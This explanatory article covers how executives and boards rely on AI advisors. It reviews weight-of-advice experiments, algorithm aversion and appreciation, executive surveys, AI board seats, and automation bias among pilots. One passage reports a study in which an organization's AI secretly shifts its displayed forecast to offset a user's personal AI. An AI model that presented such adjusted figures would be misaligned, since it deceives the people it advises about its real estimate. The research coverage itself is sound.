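# Executives and AI advisors: how strategic decisions get handed over, and how people stay in control

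## What it means to hand strategy to an AI advisor

Executives have long taken strategic advice from analysts, consultants, bankers and lawyers, and increasingly they also take it from software. An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends or evaluates a course of action while a person keeps the formal right to decide. Research on AI advisors draws on the psychology of advice, studies of pilots and doctors who work with automated equipment, and management research. AI advice is sometimes better than an executive's own judgment, so the practical problem is knowing when to defer to it, and whether people who do could still notice an error, refuse the advice and change course.

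### A board and an acquisition

Imagine a company that makes industrial pumps. Its managers want to buy a smaller competitor for $400 million, about a third of the company's own value. Only the board can approve the purchase, so the managers send its nine directors a sixty-page analysis a few days before they meet. An AI system wrote nearly all of it, including the sales forecast, the estimated savings from merging the factories, the list of risks and the recommendation to buy.

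One director knows the industry and had guessed, before opening the papers, that the target was worth $300 million. The AI system puts it at $400 million. After reading, she settles on $380 million. Psychologists would describe her shift by its weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (380 − 300) / (400 − 300) = 0.8

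Reliance is how far a person's decision follows advice. It can be measured as a weight, where 0 means that the person ignored the analysis and 1 means that they adopted its figure outright. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) follows earlier work on automation in distinguishing reliance, which is behavior, from trust, which is an attitude. A director may distrust the software and still vote with it because she has had no time to work out an alternative.

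Whether a weight of 0.8 was a mistake depends on what the target is worth. Overreliance means following advice that one should have rejected, and underreliance means rejecting advice that one should have followed. Suppose a second director sees that the analysis has a section on customer contracts and so never opens the contracts. This is automation bias, which means treating a machine's output as a substitute for checking, so its errors go unnoticed. A third director discounts the valuation because software produced it, though he would have accepted the same pages from an investment bank. He shows algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for the same reason. Experiments have found both under different conditions, and as Hill points out, neither result supports the claim that executives always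 defer to AI or always reject it.

Two rates separate good reliance from bad. The correct-rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject, and the correct-acceptance rate is the share of right recommendations that they accept. If a board receives fifteen right recommendations and five wrong ones, and rejects only one of the wrong ones, its correct-acceptance rate is 100% and its correct-rejection rate is 20%. The board ends up with the right answer sixteen times out of twenty, only one more than if it had accepted everything, because it accepted four of the five wrong recommendations.

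If the pump company leaves valuation to the system for enough years, it may find that nobody on its staff can value a target without it. This is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it. The company would want to keep meaningful control, which means that people set the aims, can understand and refuse a recommendation, would notice a bad one, and can withdraw the system. The nine directors have some of this control, since they can vote no and cancel the software contract. It is much harder to establish whether they would notice a bad recommendation, because of the kind of decision they face.

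### Why bad strategic advice is hard to detect

A strategic decision is a choice that commits much of an organization's resources or direction, is hard to reverse and shows its results late. *Inside the C-Suite* (Capgemini Research Institute, 2026) uses a similar working definition, and its examples include entering or leaving a market, major investments, mergers and competitive repositioning.

The purchase differs from a routine decision such as pricing a spare part. If software sets that price badly, sales drop within days, a manager sees it, and the company changes the price back. Thousands of such decisions a year soon add up to a track record. Something similar happened in financial trading, where competition quickly pushed decisions toward algorithms once an accepted measure showed that they performed better. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this analogy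 but says that in strategy, feedback is slower, causes are harder to attribute and the objective is less well defined.

Suppose the pump company goes ahead, and after four years the merged firm earns far less than forecast. The AI system may have overestimated sales. But managers may also have botched the integration, a rival may have cut prices in response, or interest rates may have risen, and nobody can rerun the four years without the purchase to compare. If the directors refuse, they learn even less, because the merged firm never exists and its forecast can't be checked. The company makes perhaps one such purchase in a decade. By the time there is any evidence about the forecast, the supplier will have replaced the underlying model several times, so even clear evidence would be about a system no longer in use.

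Strategic decisions are also hard to reverse. A director who finds an error in the analysis a year after the vote is too late, because the company has already closed a factory and merged two sales forces. Any useful check therefore has to happen before the company commits, when the directors have only the analysis, their own knowledge and any independent evidence they have gathered.

### Four tiers of delegation

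Executives can hand over strategy to varying degrees. A delegation tier describes how much discretion an AI system has, from supplying information to making major commitments. Csaszar and colleagues distinguish four tiers and compare them to the career of a human strategist. The last column below applies their scheme to the pump company.

| Tier | Comparable role | What the AI system does | At the pump company |
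|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | Scans, summarizes and organizes information | Summarizes the target's accounts and the trade press |
| 2. Tactical recommender | Associate | Generates options and arguments within a frame that people set | Compares ways to finance a purchase that managers have in mind |
| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | Carries out recurring decisions under explicit limits | Changes pump prices daily within a 5% band |
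| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or executes major commitments | Picks the target and proposes the purchase, or makes the bid itself |

Higher tiers need more governance. In the first tier, people keep the right to make every decision and can easily correct errors. Csaszar and colleagues describe this use as already widespread. The third tier needs audits and rules for passing difficult cases to a person. In the fourth, questions of authority and liability become binding constraints.

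The tiers rank how much discretion the AI has. The same essay ranks the difficulty of the reasoning separately, using four levels of causal reasoning that run from extending a trend to inventing a new business model. Evaluating an acquisition is only at the second level, but mergers are in the top tier of delegation because the stakes are high and feedback is slow. The essay therefore predicts that AI will gain discretion first where people can measure its performance, and it names four conditions that govern the pace, including reversibility and clear liability.

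The one awkward part of the scheme is that its fourth tier covers both systems that propose major moves and systems that enact them. If a system proposes an acquisition but nine directors vote on it, the system has, on paper, no more power than the associate in the second tier. Placing it beside the chief executive makes sense only because proposing can sometimes amount to deciding.

### Formal handover and handover in fact

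In a formal handover, an organization transfers a decision right. The pump company's board, for example, might pass a resolution that lets software set prices within the 5% band. The resolution records the transfer and its limit, and the board can revoke it. In a de facto handover, the same people keep the decision right but sign what the system proposes. No document records the change, and the directors may not be aware of it.

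One way to tell whether the board handed the decision to the AI advisor is to ask what it would have done if the same system had recommended against the purchase in an equally polished report. If the directors would have voted no just as readily, the recommendation settled the matter. Real boards can seldom make that comparison, but experimenters can make it by giving different advice to similar people.

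Hill acknowledges that long before AI, executives could sign what they had not examined, because analysts, professional advisers and information systems have always separated the people who form a judgment from the people who authorize it. Generative AI can add volume, speed and an easy supply of explanations that look complete. Hill also describes how this separation can do damage even when everyone involved is competent. For example, an analysis might value an acquisition target at $400 million, provided its two largest customers renew their contracts. A summary might then reduce that condition to "some customer concentration", and the slide that reaches the board might show only the price. Hill calls this gradual loss of conditions and doubts "qualification attrition". The proposal is theoretical and based on existing literature, and Hill does not measure how often such losses happen.

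A board that in practice hands over decisions by signing an AI system's proposals may still do well if the system values companies more accurately than the directors do. Hill grants that an executive's confidence or intuition does not by itself justify rejecting an accurate recommendation. But such a board looks the same from outside whether the advice is good or bad.

### How many executives use AI for strategy

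Most of the surveys on this question come from companies that sell AI products or services. In August and September 2025, Capgemini, a consulting and technology firm, surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, at organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion. It found that 17% actively used AI to support or inform strategic decisions, meaning at several stages and as standard practice. Another 42% used it selectively, in isolated decisions, and 31% were experimenting. Only 29% said AI's main role was to augment or challenge their strategic thinking, while most of the others used it mainly for research, summaries, notes and email. In group settings such as board and executive committee meetings, 7% used it every time and 23% some of the time.

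Chief executives surveyed in 2026 sound bolder about using AI. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 of them in 33 geographies between February and April. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports that 64% were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. Respondents also estimated that AI makes 25% of their operational decisions without human intervention, which would be third-tier delegation. The polling firm Harris surveyed 900 chief executives online in February and March for Dataiku, a maker of AI software, at companies with revenue above $500 million in eight countries. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports that each of them personally makes more than 40 business-critical decisions a year that are influenced by AI, and that 80% question or challenge AI's outputs.

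None of this measures deference, and comparing two of the surveys shows why. The software company SAP commissioned Wakefield Research to poll 300 top executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. *New Research Finds That Nearly Half of Executives Trust AI Over Themselves* (SAP, 2025) reports that 44% would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned to make. In Capgemini's survey a few months later, 1% of executives said they tend to follow AI when it contradicts their judgment, and 16% said they tend to override it. The largest group, 39%, share their reasoning with the AI and work with it toward a better decision. Another 27% take the disagreement to their team, and 17% have the AI redo the analysis or produce a new recommendation.

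Being willing to change one's mind doesn't mean doing so habitually, which may explain much of the gap. The middle answers pose a more interesting problem. An executive who argues with the system for half an hour and ends up at its original recommendation would report collaboration, but her weight of advice would be 1. To measure reliance, a researcher needs her estimates from before and after the advice. To measure correct rejection, the researcher must also know which recommendations were wrong. The surveys recorded neither. The wording of the results also differs between SAP's own documents. Its press release says that 74% of executives place more confidence in AI for advice than in "family and friends", while *AI has a seat in the C-Suite* (2025), an SAP infographic on the same poll, says "colleagues and friends", which is a much stronger claim for a business decision.

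The best check on the vendors' surveys is independent research. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys, run with central banks, of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives used AI for 1.5 hours a week. In a typical working week, about 28% did not use it, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours. The American and British panels verify their members' identities and do not pay them. These precautions matter because, in research the paper cites, up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specialized groups were impostors. It is not known whether any of the vendors' surveys had this problem.

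An average of 1.5 hours a week makes it hard to believe that most executives had handed their strategy to AI by the start of 2026. But it doesn't disprove the vendors' claims. Hours don't measure influence, since ten minutes with a persuasive valuation could decide a merger. The central bank panels also include many smaller firms, the question covered AI use of every kind, and use was rising fast, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week among British executives in under a year.

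### AI systems on boards

A few organizations have given AI a place in the boardroom, usually without a vote. Capgemini Research Institute lists three examples. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, has a non-voting AI board observer called Aiden Insight, and the investment company MGX has a similar observer called Ain. At the American investor General Atlantic, a non-voting system called Ada sits with the five-person investing committee and agrees with it 80 to 90% of the time. That rate doesn't show whether Ada influenced the committee or the committee influenced Ada.

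The exception is SKAI, which Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund introduced as an independent board member with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025). *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports the fund's chief executive as saying that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator holds that the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. A recruiter of directors told Birchall that other boards have also given a bot a seat and a vote, but called the practice "very uncommon".

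Whether an AI has a vote is a poor guide to its influence on a board. SKAI casts one vote among several, but an AI without a seat can settle a question if directors use it to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. Some boards have reportedly done this, according to Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year. The minutes of such a meeting record only the directors' votes.

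## How people weigh advice against their own judgment

Board minutes can't show what directors would have decided without an AI system's analysis. Psychologists can measure the effect of advice by asking people for an answer twice, once before they see the advice and once after. In hundreds of these comparisons, people usually moved toward the advice but gave more than half the weight to their own first answer.

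### Estimate, advice, revision

In the standard experiment, called the judge-advisor system, a participant makes a numerical estimate alone, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be a person, a group or an algorithm, and many experiments pay a bonus for accuracy. Researchers use the three numbers to calculate the weight of advice. If someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130, the weight is 0.5, because the final answer is halfway between the first guess and the advice.

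*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data on 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the experimenters' description of the advisor suggested low-quality advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. The actual accuracy of the advice had no separate effect once the analysis accounted for other factors. People were responding to the advisor's reputation, which is nearly all they have to go on in a one-off experiment. The true average may be somewhat below 0.39, because some studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished.

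In the meta-analysis, when the advisor was described neutrally, people gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Executives may therefore move further toward advice about a new market than the overall averages suggest. However, in almost all the experiments people received advice through a computer from an anonymous advisor, and the experiments don't show what people do when they choose between courses of action.

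The same average weight can also come from very different behavior. A figure of 0.39 could mean that everyone moved 39% of the way toward the advice, or that 39% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separated these cases in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full, but in some studies they ignored it more often than they compromised.

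A partial shift in a director's estimate changes her vote only if it moves the estimate past the asking price. The pump company's director who first valued the target at $300 million and then read the AI system's figure of $400 million would end at $339 million if she gave the advice a weight of 0.39. If the asking price were $350 million, she would vote no with or without the advice, which would seem to have had no effect. At $330 million, the same shift would change her vote from no to yes.

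### How much weight advice deserves

A weight of 0.5 on advice is correct only if the person and the advisor are equally accurate, though researchers often treat it as the right weight. If neither source is biased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the right weight depends on the standard deviation of the person's errors (*s*), which is roughly their typical size, the same measure for the advice (*a*), and the correlation between the two errors (*r*), which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

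If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the final error is (1 − *w*) times the person's own error plus *w* times the advisor's error. The variance of that final error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

V(w) = (1 − w)²s² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s·a

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)s² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s·a = 0

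Solving for *w* gives

best weight = (s² − r·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·r·s·a)

When *s* and *a* are equal, the best weight is 0.5 for any correlation below 1, which is where the usual benchmark comes from. If the director's valuations are typically off by $30 million and the AI system's by $20 million, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI system's valuation is 900 / 1,300, or 0.69. The combined error is then $16.6 million, smaller than either one's error alone. The table shows what happens as their errors become more alike.

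| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.3 | Error if she adopts the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | $16.6 million | $21.8 million | $20 million |
| 1/3 | 0.78 | $18.9 million | $23.7 million | $20 million |
| 2/3 | 1 | $20 million | $25.4 million | $20 million |

A director who gives this advice a weight of only 0.3 does worse than one who copies it, even when her own view contains independent information. If her errors and the advisor's are unrelated, she breaks even at a weight of about 0.38, so a person who gives advice the average weight found in the meta-analysis would do almost no better than one who copies it.

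When the director's errors have a correlation of 2/3 with the AI system's, her view adds nothing, because her error behaves like the system's error plus some noise of her own. This could happen if she formed her view from the same accounts and market reports that the system used, but read them less carefully. A less accurate person can improve a decision only by having information the system lacks or by making different mistakes. This is one reason to form a view before seeing the advice.

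The formula gives too much weight to a biased advisor if *a* measures only scatter. If the AI system also overvalues targets by $20 million on average, *a*² in effect doubles from 400 to 800, and with unrelated errors the best weight falls from 0.69 to 0.53. A larger problem is that no board makes enough acquisitions to know *s*, *a* or *r* for them. A plain average is then a reasonable fallback, and would give the director an error of $18 million if the advisor is unbiased and the errors are unrelated. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, note that in an earlier comparison averaging usually beat trying to pick the better of two estimates.

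### Why people favor their own view

The most common explanation for why people give advice less weight than their own judgment is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the advisor's. This fits the evidence that people take more advice when a question is hard or when they say they know little about it, though Bailey and colleagues mention research that disputes it. Another possibility is that people worry about bad advice more than they are attracted to good advice. They would then treat an advisor of unknown quality much like a poor one, and in the meta-analysis the weights for the two did not differ reliably.

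Overconfidence is another reason people discount advice. In an experiment described below, people were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's before either had made one. People may also discount advice to protect their independence or self-esteem. Some stick with an intuition even while admitting that another judgment is more likely to be right, so persuading an executive that a system is accurate may not change what she does.

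### Algorithm aversion

People might discount advice even more when it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. In one task, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Before choosing, participants saw how the algorithm performed, how a human performed, both, or neither. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Because the algorithm was more accurate on average, avoiding it tended to leave them with worse forecasts.

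In this work, people became averse to the algorithm after seeing it err. People in the control groups, who had not seen it err, either preferred it or were indifferent. Many later writers wrongly cited the work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

The same three researchers then looked for a remedy. In the three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants could earn money by forecasting well and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes. A company that wants its managers to use a good model could therefore let them adjust it slightly. But the result also suggests that people may settle for very little control. For example, a director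 may feel that an AI valuation is her own after trimming it by 2%.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people discount advice from machines more than advice from other people. In most of their experiments, all participants saw the same number, and only its stated source differed. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The table gives the weight of advice in this and four similar experiments.

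| Task | Participants | Weight when labeled an algorithm | Weight when labeled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, against a group's average | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's rank of pop songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, against one other person | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, against one person; the algorithm used 314 people's guesses | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

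People gave more weight to the algorithm each time, even in the dating experiment. When the researchers described that experiment to 119 academics, the academics on average predicted the opposite result.

People can appreciate an algorithm and still use it too little, as the last row shows. The researchers told participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's guesses, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. If the 314 people's errors were independent, the formula gives a best weight of 314/315, or almost 1. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34. They trusted it more than the single person, but fell further short of the best weight with it.

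Logg and colleagues also repeated the control condition of the airline experiment with 403 people, who had to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, so the difference seems to come from people trusting their own estimates more than another participant's. An executive weighing an AI system against her own judgment is in the second situation, where fewer people chose the algorithm.

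### National security professionals

Participants in most of these experiments had no special knowledge. For their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees and contractors, and compared them with 301 people from an online labor market. The professionals made forecasts in their jobs more often than the lay group.

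Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and then gave probabilities for three events. The first was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016. The second was whether a North American country, the European Union or one of its members would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage before the end of that year. The third was whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. Everyone then saw advice and could revise their answers. For the three events, the advice was the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament. Half of each group read that it came from the tournament's forecasters, and half read that it came from an algorithm.

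The lay participants again gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% typical of such experiments. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. The two groups were about equally accurate when they thought the advice came from people. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the lay participants were more accurate than the professionals, because they had used the advice.

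The professionals' experience had not made them more accurate than amateurs with good advice, and it had made them less willing to take advice. This evidence is limited because the groups differed in more than expertise (nearly all the professionals were men, and they were older on average) and because accuracy was measured on only three events. On one of those events, the advice was badly wrong. The tournament put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, but a country imposed them on December 29, 2016. Ignoring that advice was no mistake, but the professionals also discounted better advice, such as the 20% chance for Tesla, which delivered 76,230 vehicles.

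The professionals also discounted human forecasters, so they were not averse to machines in particular. An executive who discounts an AI system's forecast may discount consultants' advice too. None of these professionals had worked with the algorithm before, but experts who use a machine every day can make the opposite error and stop checking it.

### Why the findings differ

Whether people had seen the algorithm fail partly explains why some studies find aversion and others find appreciation. Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of the algorithm's performance, whereas aversion in the earlier work appeared after people had watched the algorithm err. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found both patterns in one set of experiments. They asked 1,500 people to count the crowd in a photograph and labeled the advice as coming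 from an algorithm or from 5,000 other people. Participants gave more weight to advice labeled as the algorithm's than to advice labeled as other people's, and the difference grew when the crowd was harder to count. But when the advice was twice the true number, they reduced the weight they gave it by more than 14 percentage points if it was labeled as the algorithm's and by 11 if it was labeled as other people's.

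Aversion to an algorithm may also fade if its advice improves. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 people play the manager of a flood-protection organization for ten rounds. Following the first piece of advice cost players 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good. Participants didn't punish the algorithm more than a human expert after the first round, and their use of the algorithm then grew faster. The sample was small, and players learned the true water level after every round. Strategy lacks such regular feedback, and a board whose AI advisor gets its first acquisition wrong might wait a decade for a second chance to judge it.

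The kind of task matters as well. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than a human and that the decision does not need to fit a particular person's circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants supported this. People tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, for instance. Strategic decisions combine tasks that meet both conditions with tasks that don't. Forecasting an acquisition target's sales seems suited to AI, but an executive who believes her company is unlike any other has a reason to discount a recommendation based on that forecast.

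Results also depend on whether researchers measure opinions or decisions. Some of the older evidence for aversion came from people who imagined being medical patients and said whether they would follow a doctor or a computer. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that resistance to AI is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

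People can also rate an AI advisor more highly than a human one without being influenced more by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave people a lottery ticket with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. One likely reason is that when chatbots and human advisors suggested an amount, it was nearly the same, about £36. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have followed the chatbot if it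 had disagreed with a human. It does show that high ratings of an advisor are weak evidence of its influence, which is also a problem for surveys that ask executives how much they trust AI.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of AI advice by giving similar people different recommendations. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Half then saw an aggressive portfolio recommended by one AI model, half saw a cautious one recommended by another, and everyone could revise their choices. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. Four in five people made changes, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommended portfolio.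 A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect.

Participants thus took on more or less risk depending on which model advised them, but their returns relative to that risk did not detectably improve. People who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better on every count changed it as much as others did, but fewer of their changes followed the advice. Balakrishnan and others (2026), cited by Choi and colleagues, found that when people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's, the weight they choose depends only weakly on which forecast is more informative. If that holds for executives, the usual partial compromise will give too little weight to an excellent AI advisor and too much to a poor one.

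People can also pay too much for an algorithm's advice. In Hanaki, Mao and colleagues' *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (2026), participants looked at a year of prices for an unnamed stock, forecast its price 30 days later and then stated what they would pay for advice. They offered the most for a machine-learning algorithm's forecasts, although in the first experiment these were less accurate than those of professional analysts and students. In a second experiment, participants still overpaid despite frequent, detailed feedback on the quality of the advice and what they had gained from it.

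Most experiments offer one advisor at a time, but an executive may have both a company system and a personal chatbot. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, using an online game that 69 people played as part of a university course. Each participant played a city manager and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant program, then saw advice and revised the forecasts. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and labeled it as coming from the organization's AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

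When participants saw one source at a time, the fitted weights were 0.65 for the organization's AI and 0.55 each for the personal AI and the human expert. But the uncertainty was large, and the ranking depended on the method. The fitted weights count rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the participant's first forecast. When the researchers instead averaged each person's weight of advice, the human expert ranked first at 0.44, followed by the personal AI at 0.41 and the organization's AI at 0.38. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which source people favor.

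When both AI systems were on screen, participants gave their own forecast a weight of 0.35, the organization's AI 0.37, and the personal AI 0.28. Giving the two systems almost two thirds of the weight may be sensible if their errors are unrelated. But if they run on similar models, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes, and the person has reduced the weight on their own forecast for very little new information.

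A small obstacle stopped many people from getting a second opinion. In ten of the rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Some of the failures happened because they ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants didn't see the advice in any of those ten rounds.

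Liu and Sinchaisri also worked out how an organization's AI could offset the influence of a user's personal AI. If the designers of the organization's AI can predict what the personal AI will recommend, they can shift their own recommendation in the opposite direction. For example, if the right forecast is 500 and the personal AI will give 560, the organization's AI displays 440, and a user who averages the two arrives at 500. In the game, where the researchers knew the right answers, this reduced the average error from 30.3 to 24.9, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants did not know about the adjustment. An executive who saw only the 440 would take it for the system's best estimate, and if she never consulted her own assistant, she would have no second forecast to offset the shift.

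## Why experts stop checking a machine they trust

Experts who use a reliable machine every day are prone to automation bias, which psychologists first described in aviation as computers took over more cockpit work. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in professional pilots, who flew scenarios where relying on the automation could lead to errors.

### How an error gets past an expert

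Suppose the pump company's finance director receives an AI-written valuation of some small supplier every month. He checks the first ten against the accounts and finds them sound. He has plenty of other work, so he starts spending the time on that, and by the second year he reads only the summary page. Then a valuation arrives that counts one large order twice. It looks just like the earlier ones, so he signs it without opening the accounts.

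Each of these steps can be sensible. Checking is worth the trouble when

p × q × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the output contains a serious error, *q* is the chance that a check would catch it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the check. A long run of good results lowers *p* and a heavy workload raises *c*, so a busy person should check a proven system less often than a new one. The trouble is that people estimate *p* from experience, and someone who has stopped checking finds few errors. The system's record then looks better than it is, which seems to justify checking even less.

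By the formula, the $400 million acquisition is worth checking almost regardless of the system's record. Suppose an independent review costs $200,000 and catches half of all serious errors, each of which would cost the company $100 million. The review is worth its price if the chance of a serious error is above 0.4%, or one in 250. A board would have to see how hundreds of acquisitions turned out before it could be confident that the error rate was that low.

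### Errors of omission and commission

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A board makes an error of omission if the AI system's analysis leaves out a lawsuit against the acquisition target and no director looks for one. It makes an error of commission if the analysis describes the target's customer contracts as long-term and the directors vote yes, although the contracts in their own files expire next year.

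The experiment that best separates the machine's benefits from its harms used 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Over eight short flights, 100 of these events occurred. Half the students had a computerized aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

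Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They still averaged more correct responses overall than students without the aid.

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
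|---|---|---|---|
| The aid worked properly | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| The aid missed the event or gave a wrong instruction | 12 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

With the aid, the students gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally harmful, but if each mistake on those twelve events had done twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid. For a company that uses an AI advisor, then, the average accuracy of its decisions matters less than whether the advisor fails on the decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

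These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

An error of commission could mean that people never looked at the gauges, or that they looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka's group asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft when they hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. In each of 18 variations, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They generally went with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. A similar test about a car gave the same result. So people in the simulator probably made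 these errors because they didn't look at the gauges. The students had no other task to distract them, though, and nothing was at stake. If the result carries over to boards, directors who read the customer contracts alongside the AI system's summary will weigh the two sensibly, but they may not read the contracts at all.

When an AI system flags nothing, it is sometimes reasonable not to look further. Suppose one acquisition target in ten has a serious hidden problem, and the system flags 94% of such problems and raises no false alarms. If it flags nothing, the chance of a hidden problem falls from 10% to about 0.7%, and most people would search less hard. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why users miss problems that an alerting system did not flag. Organizations that use the term tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address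 only some of the causes.

### Pilots, pairs and training

Professional skill did not solve the problem in the cockpit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a test in which researchers reminded pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire, yet virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine when a false fire message appeared. Mosier's group also found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, perhaps because they had seen the equipment work so often.

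Skitka's group tested whether a second person works as a safeguard by having 144 students fly the simulator either alone or in pairs. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must check them, and some learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

Neither the second crew member nor the prompt made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Explaining the errors helped somewhat. Crews who had heard about them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 after being told that they must check, but they made no fewer errors of omission. Skitka suggests that pairs may have done no better because people put in less effort when they share a task. In earlier research, groups of three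 made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching a screen for brief flashes. A board of nine directors may therefore provide far fewer than nine independent checks.

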